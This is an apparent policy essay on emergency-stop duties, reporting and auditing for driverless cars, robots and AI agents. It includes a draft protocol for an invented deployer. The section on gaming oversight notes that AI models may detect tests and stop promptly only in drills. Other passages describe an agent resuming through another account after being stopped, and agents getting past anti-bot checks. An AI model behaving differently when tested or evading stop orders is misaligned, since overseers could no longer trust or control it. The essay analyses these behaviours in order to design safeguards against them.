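A robot maker in the European Union has to assess its machine against the safety requirements before selling it. From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will govern these assessments, replacing a 2006 directive. Most manufacturers can still declare compliance themselves. But if a machine uses self-learning software for a safety function, such as detecting a person and stopping, an outside body will have to assess it.

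Where relevant, the regulation also requires machines that move around by themselves, such as warehouse vehicles, to let a human supervisor stop and restart them from a distance, or move them to a safe position. This resembles California's duty for remote staff, except that the supervisor works for the company using the machine and no outside official has a right to call. Each member state sets its own penalties.

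In the United States, employers must report a worker's death to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) within 8 hours, and an amputation or hospital admission within 24 hours. By comparison, a robotaxi company normally has 72 hours to pass on a notice. OSHA's maximum fine is about $16,500 for a serious violation and $165,500 for a wilful or repeated one.

In June 2016, Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old worker at the car-parts maker Ajin USA in Alabama, entered a robot's station with colleagues to clear a fault. The robot restarted and crushed her. OSHA found that Ajin hadn't made sure workers cut and locked the power before going in. It proposed about $2.5 million in penalties against Ajin and two staffing agencies. Ajin later pleaded guilty to a criminal charge and had to pay a $500,000 fine and $1 million to Elsea's estate.

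That enforcement was serious, but it came after a death. The union federation AFL-CIO estimated in 2025 that OSHA's inspectors would need about 185 years to visit every workplace once, so routine inspections can't make most factories follow the rules. It helps that workers can confidentially ask for an inspection, because they see the robots every day.

### What enforcement depended on

In all three fields, enforcement has relied on some mix of four conditions, none of which an AI agent automatically meets:

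| Condition | Driverless cars | Drones | Industrial robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visible machine | Yes, with a number plate | Yes, but often too far away to identify | Yes, in a fixed workplace |
| A registered owner | The company that holds the permit | Usually, though police may struggle to look it up | The employer is known, without a register |
| A permit to withdraw | Yes, for the whole fleet | A commercial pilot's licence, but not for most hobbyists | No, though EU authorities can ban unsafe machines |
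| A victim who can complain | Fire crews, police and other drivers | Aircrews and fire agencies, often without knowing whom to blame | Injured workers, their colleagues and unions |

Factory robots show that a regulator can do without permits if the machine stays in one place and the people it endangers know who owns it. Drones are the hardest case because a hobbyist can fly one away before anyone identifies the owner, and a regulator cannot impose a $75,000 fine without knowing whom to fine.

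## Complying on paper and gaming the measures

A regulator that knows whom to fine still has to find out whether the company is fulfilling the rule's purpose. Companies can easily meet the wording of an emergency duty without doing so, because emergencies are rare and the company usually holds the records. BP's spill plan with the walruses was one example, and companies have found several other ways to comply only on paper.

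### Choosing what counts as a disengagement

For about a decade, companies testing automated cars in California had to file disengagement reports. A test driver's takeover counted only if safe operation required "immediate manual control". *Mutual Benefit* (2024) points out that the rule never clearly defined "immediate" or "safe operation", so each company had to judge whether a takeover was necessary. Some companies left out takeovers they considered unnecessary, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021).

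Suppose a test driver brakes because the car seems slow to yield to a fire engine. The company could later decide that the car would have stopped anyway, and report nothing. The company might be right, but nobody outside it could check.

A company could also improve its figures by driving where little goes wrong. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief technology officer, complained that companies were testing and giving demonstrations in easier places because of the reports, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. The Chinese company Baidu reported one disengagement per 206 miles in 2018 and one per 18,050 miles in 2019. Its cars are very unlikely to have become 88 times better in a year. Easier routes could have had the same effect, so the change doesn't prove that Baidu hid anything, but the figures were useless for comparing Baidu with other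 companies.

Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, concluded that the requirement was too imprecise to produce uniform and complete reports. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, put part of the blame on readers, who treated the reports as a ranking even though the DMV had described them as records of each company's testing. Lin and colleagues expect people to make the same mistake with other AI systems. They want anyone who compares systems to state first what was counted, how many chances there were for it to happen, under what conditions, and who did the counting.

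The California DMV dropped the disengagement reports in 2026 because they revealed little about safety, and noted that the industry collectively opposed expanding them. The decision was mostly right, but the reports had some value. Chen and Shladover cite an analysis that found 68 per cent of disengagements happened when a collision would otherwise have been imminent.

Part of the problem also remains, because a company now has to report a test driver's takeover only if the driver was responding to a system failure. If the car misjudges a fire scene while all its equipment is working, the takeover might not count, and the company also decides whether it does.

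AI agents would make this kind of measure even easier to game. Suppose a deployer has to report how often its staff stop an agent in an emergency, and they do so 50 times in a million tasks. If the deployer then gives its agents nine million calendar look-ups as well, the rate falls to 5 per million, although the dangerous work is no safer. Deployers should therefore report separate rates for different kinds of task. Regulators should also collect counts from the hospitals, banks and dispatch centres that had to deal with the agents.

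### What Cruise left out

Cruise's conduct after the crash of 2 October 2023 is the best-documented case of a driverless-car company withholding facts. Its car hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her 20 feet. An investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, published by Cruise (2024), found that more than 100 employees had been told about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day.

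Cruise planned to play officials a 45-second video and answer any questions. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing all of it clearly. Cruise's staff didn't mention the dragging, even though they could see that the video was freezing. That afternoon the video played properly for San Francisco officials, who noticed the dragging and asked about it.

| Authority | What Cruise disclosed on 3 October | When the rest followed | Penalty |
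|---|---|---|---|
| California DMV | By the DMV's account, video that ended when the car first stopped | Full video on 13 October | Suspension of both driverless permits, October 2023 |
| NHTSA | A spoken summary and a written report that omitted the dragging, and a copy of the full video | Written account on 3 November | $1.5 million, September 2024 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | A telephone call that omitted the dragging | Full video on 19 October | $112,500, June 2024 |
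| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | Full video, played several times | Nothing further needed | None |

The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency. It then suspended Cruise's permits, although the California State Assembly's hearing paper says that it "revoked" the company's permit. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) suspended the commercial permit on the grounds that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. A second California DMV *Order of Suspension* (2023) stopped driverless testing the same day, on the grounds that continuing it posed an unreasonable risk. Both orders let Cruise apply for reinstatement once it had corrected the problems, but it never got its driverless permits back.

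The other penalties took longer. The California Public Utilities Commission accused Cruise of giving it incomplete information and making misleading public comments. A Cruise employee said he had offered to show the commission's analyst the video by phone, but the analyst swore that the employee had not. Cruise offered to pay $75,000, and a commission judge asked why it shouldn't pay more. It paid $112,500, which Claims Journal (2024) describes as the maximum, at $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld the information. At that rate, withholding it for a year would have cost about $2.7 million.

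NHTSA's *Consent Order* concerned Cruise's written crash reports. The agency's form asks for a description of what happened before, during and after a crash, but Cruise's one-day and ten-day reports both omitted the dragging. Cruise then reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four that covered low-speed crashes. The order also required Cruise to file extra reports for at least two years on matters such as traffic violations and software updates.

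In November 2024, Cruise admitted a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record to influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. The company agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors deferred the case for three years on condition that it cooperated and set up a safety compliance programme.

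Quinn Emanuel had reached a milder conclusion ten months earlier. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but didn't find that Cruise had meant to mislead them. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but Cruise and GM were its clients, and it didn't interview any of the regulators.

The fines totaled about $2.1 million. Cruise was losing more than $7 million a day in 2023, so this was less than a third of one day's losses. The suspension did the company far more harm because it stopped the business.

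An AI agent's deployer could leave out facts in a similar way. Suppose an agent floods a dispatch centre with calls, stops when told to, and starts again ten minutes later through another telephone account. The deployer could send the regulator an accurate log that ends at the first stop. To prevent this, a rule could require the deployer to preserve the whole log and hand over the entries for a fixed period before and after the incident. It could also require a written account of everything the agent did after the order to stop, with a named person responsible for its accuracy. Sending the same file to every authority involved would also help, since San Francisco's officials saw footage that the DMV says it didn't see.

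### Volkswagen's two sets of emissions

Cruise's car behaved badly and the company left that out of its reports. Volkswagen built cars that behaved well whenever a regulator measured them.

In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure emissions from three diesel cars on American roads, in a study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had met the limit in a California laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit on the road as well, so the standard was achievable.

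Volkswagen's software looked for signs of a laboratory test, such as a steering wheel that didn't turn while the wheels did. It ran the emissions controls fully when it detected a test and turned them down otherwise. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed the cars' high road emissions on technical faults and unusual driving conditions. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after American regulators had refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and Volkswagen later pleaded guilty in the United States and paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

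Operators can also evade enforcement by treating regulators differently from other users. In 2017 the *New York Times* revealed that Uber had used a tool called Greyball to identify officials who were trying to catch its drivers operating illegally. The app showed these officials fake cars, and real drivers didn't pick them up. A deployer of AI agents could similarly recognize a regulator's telephone number or test account and send the call straight to its best engineer, while a hospital's call waited in the queue. AI models can also sometimes detect when they are being tested, so an agent might stop promptly in a drill but not in a real emergency, even if nobody designed it to.

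The remedy is to compare ordinary use with the official test, which is how Volkswagen was caught. A regulator could call from numbers the company doesn't know and check the results against the waiting times that emergency crews record. If official tests get an answer in ten seconds and fire captains wait ten minutes, that gap is equivalent to the difference between Volkswagen's emissions in the laboratory and on the road.

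### Self-driving for customers, driver assistance for the regulator

A company can avoid the rules if its product falls outside their definition. California's law covers technology that can drive a car "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". In December 2016, Uber put self-driving Volvos on San Francisco's streets without getting a $150 permit, arguing that the cars weren't autonomous because an employee was monitoring them. The DMV rejected the argument and revoked the registrations of 16 cars within about a week, and Uber took its cars to Arizona.

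Tesla has been more successful with a similar argument. Its Full Self-Driving system can steer, brake and change lanes in city traffic, but the driver has to keep watching the road. Tesla told the DMV that this requirement made it a driver-assistance system, so it did not file disengagement reports for customers who used it. When Tesla started a ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area in July 2025, it put a human driver in each car, so it didn't need a driverless permit. Meanwhile, it sold the system under a name that suggested the car drove itself. In December 2025 the DMV adopted a judge's finding that this marketing was misleading.

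For emergency purposes, there is a fair argument for exempting these cars, because a firefighter can shout at the person in the driver's seat, and that person can move the car. The argument is much weaker if the driver has stopped paying attention.

The California DMV has made it somewhat harder for manufacturers to relabel autonomous vehicles as driver assistance. It may now consider a manufacturer's own demonstrations, reports from other regulators, and media coverage when deciding whether a vehicle counts as autonomous.

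The equivalent for AI agents would be a deployer that calls its agent an "assistant" because a user approves what it does. That label is accurate if the user reads each payment before approving it, but if the user approves 200 actions with one click in four seconds, nobody is supervising the agent. A regulator should therefore ignore the product's name and look at how many actions the agent takes between approvals and whether a person had time to read those actions.

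### The ambulance that couldn't carry the patient

English ambulance services used to have a target of reaching most life-threatening calls within eight minutes. A paramedic arriving by motorbike or car met the target but couldn't take the patient to hospital. In 2017, NHS England reported that one in four patients who needed hospital treatment, more than a million people a year, had a "hidden wait" for a suitable vehicle after the service had met its target.

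The target had some value, since a paramedic on a motorbike can restart a heart. But it also gave ambulance services a reason to send whatever would arrive first. Under the new standards, when a patient in the second most urgent category needs to go to hospital, the response time is measured until a vehicle that can take them there arrives.

California's 30-second rule for driverless cars has the same weakness as the old target. A company can meet it with staff who answer immediately but can't get the car out of the way.

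A better measure would run from the official's call until the car is out of the way or the official can drive it. For AI agents, the worst version of the problem would be a deployer whose emergency line is answered at once by a contractor or chatbot that can only open a support ticket. The time should be measured until the agent's last action on the caller's system. The caller can find that time in its own records, so the deployer can't improve it by answering faster.

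### Whether surprise checks work

Unannounced drills are the obvious way to test an emergency line. If a company fails one call in ten, a regulator that makes one test call a month has a 72 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure in a year (1 − 0.9¹²), and 29 calls would raise this to about 95 per cent. But a line that works on normal days and fails during a blackout would pass almost every time. To find this weakness, the regulator would have to place dozens of calls at once or stage a mock power cut. It would also need to agree with the company in advance on how to prove that a drill is genuine, since criminals already impersonate officials.

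There is little direct evidence on drills for driverless cars, but surprise inspections have improved safety in other fields. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) studied workplaces that California's safety agency had chosen at random for inspection. Injuries fell 9.4 per cent more than at similar workplaces that the agency hadn't inspected, and the cost of injuries fell 26 per cent more. They found no sign that the inspections had led to job losses.

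The benefit can also be brief. American hospitals have unannounced accreditation inspections that last several days. Michael Barnett, Andrew Olenski and Anupam Jena (2017) found that 7.03 per cent of older patients admitted during an inspection week died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent of those admitted in the weeks before and after. The difference is small, but it suggests staff behaved differently while inspectors were in the building. A test call works better if the company learns it was a test only after handling the call.

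Dispatch centres' records would show what happens outside drills. The public knows about the 53-minute hold during San Francisco's blackout because the city tracked its own calls to Waymo. These records have gaps too. In early 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority used 911 calls to show regulators that driverless cars were stopping in traffic for minutes to hours, according to the California State Assembly. It believed the calls covered only a fraction of the stops, because most happened late at night and many people wouldn't think to call 911 about a parked car. Dispatch records are probably best used to check a company's reports, since the company should explain any incident that appears only in the city's records.

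### Who pays the auditor

Some facts are only in the company's logs, so someone independent has to be able to read them. Lin and colleagues note that the operator knows the most about its system but also has an interest in what an evaluation finds. Hiring an outside auditor doesn't solve this if the company chooses and pays the auditor.

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran a two-year experiment there with the state regulator and 473 factories. In the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

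Duflo and colleagues changed the auditors' incentives for a random half of the factories. The regulator assigned the auditors at random, and a central fund paid them a fixed fee. Other engineers repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the dirtiest cut it most.

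The experiment made all these changes together, so it can't show exactly how much each one mattered. But a later experiment by the same four economists (2018) suggests that inspecting more often isn't enough. They doubled the rate of government inspections at a random group of Gujarat factories and chose the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly, apparently because the regulator's inspectors were already good at finding the worst polluters. California's workplace inspections did better, so the effect of random checks probably depends on what inspectors would otherwise do.

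Most of the Gujarat method would suit AI agents. A regulator could assign auditors to deployers, pay the auditors from a fund that all deployers contribute to, and have a second auditor recheck a sample of the logs. Rechecking a log is easier than rechecking a chimney's emissions, as long as the deployer can't alter the log. Logs contain users' private messages, so auditors should see only the entries from around an incident or drill, and should be required to keep them confidential. California's DMV already has confidentiality agreements with the outside experts who review safety cases.

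Penalties for misleading a regulator matter most when they threaten the business. Volkswagen confessed when it couldn't get its new models approved, and Cruise lost far more from its suspension than from its fines. But companies that expect to lose their permits whenever they report a mistake will report fewer mistakes. Under a sensible compromise in American aviation, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a confidential safety programme within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension for it, unless it involved a crime or an accident. A similar rule for AI agents would treat a deployer leniently for promptly reporting a failure and severely for hiding one.

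### The cost to small companies

Checks like these would cost a small company much more, in proportion to its size, than a large one. Suppose, using invented figures, that an emergency line, secure logs and audits cost $2 million a year. A deployer with ten million users would pay 20 cents per user, while one with 10,000 users would pay $200 per user and probably close. Large companies could then support strict verification because it keeps competitors out.

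Something like this happened when the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023) found that websites quickly cut the number of outside technology suppliers they used by about 15 per cent. They tended to drop the smaller ones, and market concentration among suppliers rose by 17 per cent.

The objection is a good reason to share the costs. Small deployers could use a joint answering service, if its staff could actually pause their agents, and contributions to the audit fund could depend on revenue. The objection is a weaker reason to exempt small companies completely, because a small deployer's agent can jam a dispatch centre as badly as a large one's, and a large deployer could split itself into small companies to qualify. Exemptions would still make sense for some agents, such as those that can contact only their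 own user.

Large companies also complain about the burden of verification. The California DMV had proposed that companies testing driverless cars explain what caused each instance of hard braking and what they had done about it, but it dropped this requirement as potentially burdensome. It also dropped a plan to issue a permit to each remote assistant, which is reasonable because remote assistants advise the car and don't drive it. Dropping the explanations is harder to defend, because a company that wants to prevent more hard braking has to work out the cause anyway.

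## Fitting the rules to general AI agents

### The case for copying the rules

A company that runs AI agents for the public should expect that a dispatcher or a hospital will one day ask it to stop an agent. If the company hasn't decided who answers, whom to believe and what to switch off, an employee will have to make those decisions during the emergency, as Knight Capital's engineers did. Filing a plan in advance makes the company decide while mistakes are still easy to correct.

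Planning also counters companies' incentive to avoid learning about failures. Reed and colleagues point out that regulation can discourage companies from monitoring their AI closely, because finding evidence of failures creates a duty to act on them, and a company that monitors poorly can plead ignorance. A company that has filed a plan for agents jamming an emergency line can't easily claim it didn't foresee this.

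Even a poor emergency plan contains a telephone number, which Scott Shambaugh did not have when an anonymous agent attacked him. A plan also gives outsiders a standard to invoke. If an agent flooded a hospital's servers today, the hospital would have to argue about what a reasonable company would have done, with little established practice to cite. If the company had promised to stop its agents within two minutes, the hospital could cite that promise. The American Federal Trade Commission has long treated broken promises in published privacy policies as deceptive, so it could probably treat a broken emergency promise the same way without a new law.

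Agents are in some ways easier to handle than cars, because nobody has to travel to a stranded agent and a company can pause ten thousand of them with one command. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents it examined. Four others acted autonomously with no documented stop option, and some business platforms could only stop all of a customer's agents at once. The user or the deployer generally holds these controls, so a protocol would mainly have to let outsiders request a pause or stop.

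### An agent has no declared territory

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can list every situation a driverless car might meet, even within its operational design domain, but testers can at least try to cover the essential ones. A general agent might book a dentist appointment, argue with an insurer and edit a website within an hour, and its deployer can't know the day before which of these it will do.

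*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes defining such a domain for AI systems in general, including the field of application and the people involved. That would suit a program that sorts job applications, but a general agent's field of application changes with each request.

The permit proposal in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* describes the agent instead of its surroundings. The developer or deployer would give a regulator the agent's permitted actions, a limit on its unsupervised steps, and evidence that shorter sequences of actions are safe. The regulator would then decide whether to allow deployment. If experience shows that every sequence of up to *T* − 1 actions carries very little risk, the regulator can allow sequences of *T*. This is a cautious way to raise the limit, but an agent with 20 kinds of action has about 10 trillion (20¹⁰)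 possible ten-step sequences, so the regulator would have to rely on a small sample of them.

The proposal also counts the actions of cooperating agents together, so an agent couldn't avoid its limit by handing work to a helper. It has no solution for agents whose actions add up by chance, such as hundreds of agents working for different people that all call the same dispatch centre. The limit is meant to prevent human extinction and is poorly suited to smaller emergencies, because it counts a call to a florist and a call to 911 as one action each.

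*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes setting limits on agents by field of use. Simple classifiers would use the model's internal activity to measure how rigidly an agent holds its preferences, how far it proceeds without asking, and how persistently it pursues a goal. "Agency sliders" would raise or lower these traits by altering that activity. Regulators could then require lower settings in sensitive fields, and insurers could charge more for higher ones.

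An agent's persistence matters to a dispatch centre, because one that gives up after two engaged tones causes less trouble than one that keeps redialling. But Boddy and Joseph have only proposed the sliders and say the approach still needs testing. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights could also turn the sliders back up.

A simpler approach is to restrict the actions that are hardest to undo, such as final submissions and payments. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) describe checkpoints as fixed pauses for human review, regardless of how confident the agent is. A deployer could promise a checkpoint before every payment over $50 without knowing which shops the agent will visit.

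The lack of a defined territory is a bigger problem for a general safety certificate than for an emergency protocol. A regulator would need to know where an agent might go to certify it as safe everywhere, while a dispatcher only needs it to stay off the emergency lines. A deployer could declare a short list of places where its agents need special permission, such as emergency numbers, police tip lines and hospital systems, and leave the rest of the internet undeclared. The list would miss some places, perhaps a small clinic or a water company, but a keep-out order could add them during an emergency.

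### An agent may have several operators

A robotaxi company knows its cars, its staff and its streets, but knowledge of an AI agent is split among its developer, deployer and user. The deployer adapts the model for the setting where harm occurs, but Reed and colleagues note that it is often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the companies that make the tools an agent uses often fall outside the main categories of the EU's AI Act.

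It can even be unclear what counts as one agent. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) note in *How to Count AIs* that a "single" agent is often a group of running copies based on several models, and that agents can copy themselves, split and merge.

Several legal scholars would deal with this by registering agents, much as states register companies:

- Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, wants a public record of who is accountable for an agent and where to serve legal papers.
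- Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes a basic tier that gives an agent an identifier, a standard tier that offers legal protections as a reason to join, and a full tier that requires a surety bond, which guarantees money for claims.
- *How to Count AIs* proposes a public register of "A-corps", which would tie an AI's actions to known people. Existing state company registries could run it.

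Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, is considering something similar. In a commentary for Fortune (2026), its Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, who runs Norm Ai, proposed an "artificial intelligence company" whose affairs an AI agent would direct. According to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*, the company would have to log its actions and have one human or corporate member responsible for keeping it funded. PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* adds that it could operate only within a supervised trial scheme, and that the member would lose limited liability for underfunding the company or using it for fraud.

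These proposals would mostly help people who want to sue. Serving legal papers can wait a few days, but a dispatcher whose lines are jammed needs the agent stopped immediately, and the registered member may not know how to stop it. A register would help much more in an emergency if each entry included a phone number staffed by someone who can pause the agent.

An emergency rule also doesn't have to wait for lawmakers to settle who is liable. Drivers generally have to stop after a crash whether or not they caused it, and a court decides who was at fault later. Similarly, the law could require whoever can stop an agent fastest to answer emergency calls about it, even if somebody else pays for the damage.

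### An agent doesn't need a road or a permit

The California DMV could stop Cruise because Cruise needed to use California's streets. Someone who downloads a model's weights can run an agent in a country with no such rules and use it to target a hospital in another. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* concedes that malicious operators could get around its limits and relies on legal penalties in those cases, but these require an identified defendant within a court's jurisdiction.

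The EU's AI Act covers providers based anywhere if they sell in the EU or people there use their systems' output, but it is hard to enforce, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. Providers mostly classify their own systems, and in one expert study of 106 uses of AI, nearly 40 per cent didn't clearly fit a risk category. The EU's AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025. It pays senior technical staff $52,000 to $109,000, while the European offices of leading AI companies pay $241,000 to $422,000.

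Draft EU guidelines from May 2026 would close one gap by treating a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. A bare disclaimer wouldn't be enough if such uses were foreseeable. More agents would then have to go into the EU's public register, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) objects that the register records only that a system exists and who provides it, and doesn't restrict what the system does. Reed and colleagues similarly object that the Act's detailed procedures let a regulator check that a test took place without judging whether it made anything safer. California's list of fifteen topics for a first responder plan has the same weakness.

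Hadfield's proposal deals better with foreign operators. Everyone who deals with an agent would have to check its registration, as employers check whether someone may legally work. A regulator could use revocation as an "off-switch", because nobody could lawfully do business with an agent whose registration had been revoked. A foreign company would have to register if it wanted customers. Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check a downloaded model that it uses only internally, partly because such models were then well behind the frontier. Many are now far more capable than GPT-4, Hadfield's point of comparison, so this gap in the proposal matters more.

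The American telephone network already works roughly this way. Since September 2021, phone companies may not accept calls directly from a voice provider that is missing from the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database. In August 2025 the FCC removed more than 1,200 providers, cutting them off from the rest of the network. But YouMail, which sells call blocking, estimates that Americans received about 50 billion automated calls in 2021 and 53 billion in 2024. Many of these were legitimate reminders, and the total might have been higher without the database, but registration didn't stop unwanted calls.

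This is the most serious difference between cars and agents, because no duty on operators will constrain a determined attacker who has downloaded a model's weights. The rules could still prevent a lot of accidental harm, because companies with customers and bank accounts have reasons to comply.

### Four places to attach the duty

| Who has the duty | What they could do in an emergency | Agents they would miss |
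|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Cut off access to the model | Those running on downloaded weights or able to switch to another developer's model |
| Hosted agent service | Pause one agent or all of them | Those that people run themselves or that companies build for their own use |
| Deployer in a regulated sector | Stop its own agents | Everyone else's, including any that attack it |
| Gatekeepers, such as payment firms and websites | Refuse a payment, visit or call | Those that pass for people or don't need that gatekeeper |

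There are few model developers, so they are easy to find. Nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined used models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. But nine let the customer choose which developer's model to use, so cutting off one model might not stop the agent. The developer may also see only the account of the company hosting the agents, and cutting off that account would stop the agents of all the company's users. The EU's voluntary code for developers doesn't discuss emergency stops at the model level, according to Gardhouse and colleagues.

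A hosted agent service, usually the deployer, is in a better position because it runs each agent and can pause one without affecting the others. If it sells to businesses that set up their own agents, it may not know what a particular agent is for, but it can still stop that agent.

In regulated sectors, a regulator can reach AI suppliers through their customers. Reed and colleagues describe how British financial firms must make outsourcing suppliers cooperate with the regulator and give it access to data and premises. Suppliers responded by offering contract terms written for financial firms. A regulator could add an emergency line to those terms. The British Treasury can also designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system. Designated suppliers must then complete yearly self-assessments and incident exercises. But a bank can stop only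 the agents it uses itself, and an attack would come from someone else's agent.

Gatekeepers are the only group on the list that can do much about an agent running on someone's own computer. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that software's usual division into clients, which make requests, and servers, which answer them, offers ways to control agents that are arguably stronger than the law's control over human representatives. A bank's server can refuse a transfer whether the request comes from Ohio or from a country with no AI law.

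However, the gatekeeper has to recognize the agent. Staufer and colleagues report that the company Browser Use markets its agent's ability to get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human". Perplexity, which makes an AI browser, argues that an assistant fetching pages for its user may ignore robots.txt because it works like a human assistant.

Gatekeepers can also abuse this power. In December 2010, without a court order, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks. A law that makes payment firms cut off agents should therefore require a specific order, a short time limit and a way to appeal.

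It seems best to put the main duty on hosted services and have developers keep a backup line for when a service doesn't respond. Gatekeepers could deal with the agents that neither the services nor the developers can reach.

### A one-page protocol

Suppose an invented company, Tansy, runs an agent for two million users that browses the web, sends emails, makes payments and places phone calls. Tansy is the deployer and rents its model from a developer. This is a first draft of its emergency protocol, with some deadlines borrowed from California's rules for cars:

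1. *Contact.* Tansy answers its emergency line within 30 seconds at any hour. Two people who can see and pause every agent work on this line and do nothing else. In every email, web request and phone call, an agent gives the line's number and a code for its own running copy.
2. *Recognized senders.* Dispatch centres, police and fire departments, hospitals and national cyber incident teams may register a call-back number and a list of their phone lines and websites. Tansy obeys unregistered callers for up to an hour while it checks them, if they only want agents kept away from their own lines or websites.
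3. *Permitted orders.* A recognized sender may order Tansy to pause particular agents, or to keep all its agents away from particular phone lines or websites, for up to 24 hours at a time. The last agent must comply within two minutes of the order. No order may make Tansy disclose a user's data, pay anyone or start a new task.
4. *Safe state.* A paused agent has ten seconds to finish or undo its current step. Tansy then withdraws its access to tools, cancels any work it has scheduled or handed on, and tells the user what is unfinished.
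5. *Contact with emergency services.* An agent may ring an emergency number only if its user asks or appears to be in immediate danger. It begins by stating that it is an AI agent and where help is needed. If more than ten agents ring one centre within five minutes, Tansy holds further calls until its staff have spoken to the centre. An agent may not send the police a form or email that its user hasn't read.
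6. *Reporting.* Within 24 hours of an order, Tansy sends the regulator and the sender a full log of what the affected agents did, from an hour before the order to an hour after it.
7. *Drills.* Twice a year, without warning, the regulator arranges for registered senders to place dozens of orders at once, and publishes how long the agents took to stop.

Keeping two people on the line around the clock would take about ten employees. At $100,000 each, that is $1 million a year, or 50 cents per user.

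### Four hundred agents ring one dispatch centre

Suppose a faulty update makes Tansy's agents mistake a routine message from a fitness watch for a fall alert, and 400 of them try to ring the same dispatch centre within an hour. If each call takes 90 seconds, the calls add up to ten hours of work. A centre with four call-takers couldn't keep up, and people having heart attacks would have to wait.

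Simpler devices have caused a similar problem. The *New York Times* reported that the emergency centre in Summit County, Colorado, received 185 automatic crash calls between 13 and 22 January 2023. Virtually all came from Apple watches and phones that had misclassified skiing as a collision.

The clause on emergency services works well here. The calls arrive about nine seconds apart, so Tansy starts holding them after about a minute and a half. This leaves the centre with ten false calls, or about 15 minutes of work. The clause on contact matters less because the dispatchers may be too busy to ring Tansy, but under the draft Tansy's staff ring the dispatchers.

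The same clause would fail badly after an earthquake, when hundreds of users might really need help. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that automatic kill switches depend on somebody specifying the right trigger in advance, and a count of calls doesn't show whether the cause is a software fault or a disaster. The draft should require each agent to tell its user immediately that the call is on hold and offer to connect them directly. That doesn't help someone unconscious, so dispatch centres should choose the limit themselves and be able to lift it with one message.

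The limit also misses calls spread across many centres. If the 400 agents each called once and the calls were split evenly among 100 centres, each centre would get four calls, too few to reach the limit. Tansy could add a national limit. If its agents normally made 20 emergency calls an hour across the country, 400 would be an obvious warning.

If these agents ran on users' own machines, nobody could hold the calls. The agents would probably reach the telephone network through internet calling services, which could block them once the centre worked out which services they were using. The makers of the agent software could publish a correction, but each user would have to install it.

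### A hospital asks every agent to keep out

Suppose intruders have broken into a hospital's network, and an engineer wants all AI agents off its systems so that the intruders' activity is easier to see. The clause on permitted orders covers this. Tansy tells its agents to avoid the hospital's websites, and any already there must leave within two minutes.

Proving who is calling may be difficult. When criminals attacked Ireland's health service in May 2021, it switched off all its IT systems and lost its email and networked phone lines. A hospital in that position couldn't answer a call-back on its registered number. The draft's one-hour rule for unregistered callers would still work, even though obeying a stranger looks like the weakest part of the draft. The engineer could call from a personal mobile, and the rule would give the national cyber incident team time to confirm the order.

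The clause on safe states fits AI agents less well. Suppose 3,000 Tansy users have business with the hospital that day. Most of it is probably appointments and bills, which can wait. But one agent may be passing a diabetic patient's glucose readings to a clinic. Tansy would tell the patient that the readings had stopped, and the patient would then ring a hospital whose phones don't work. The hospital, like Tansy, needs a plan that sets out beforehand which connections to keep and what patients should do without the others.

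The order may also miss some of the hospital's systems. If an outside supplier runs the appointments page at a different web address, Tansy's agents will keep using it unless the hospital has put that address on its registered list.

A bigger problem is that the engineer wanted every agent to leave, but this order reaches only Tansy's. Calling the companies behind 30 agents would take two hours at four minutes a call. The national team should be able to send one order to all registered services. The intruders' agents would ignore it, but once the legitimate agents had left, any automated traffic still on the network would look more suspicious.

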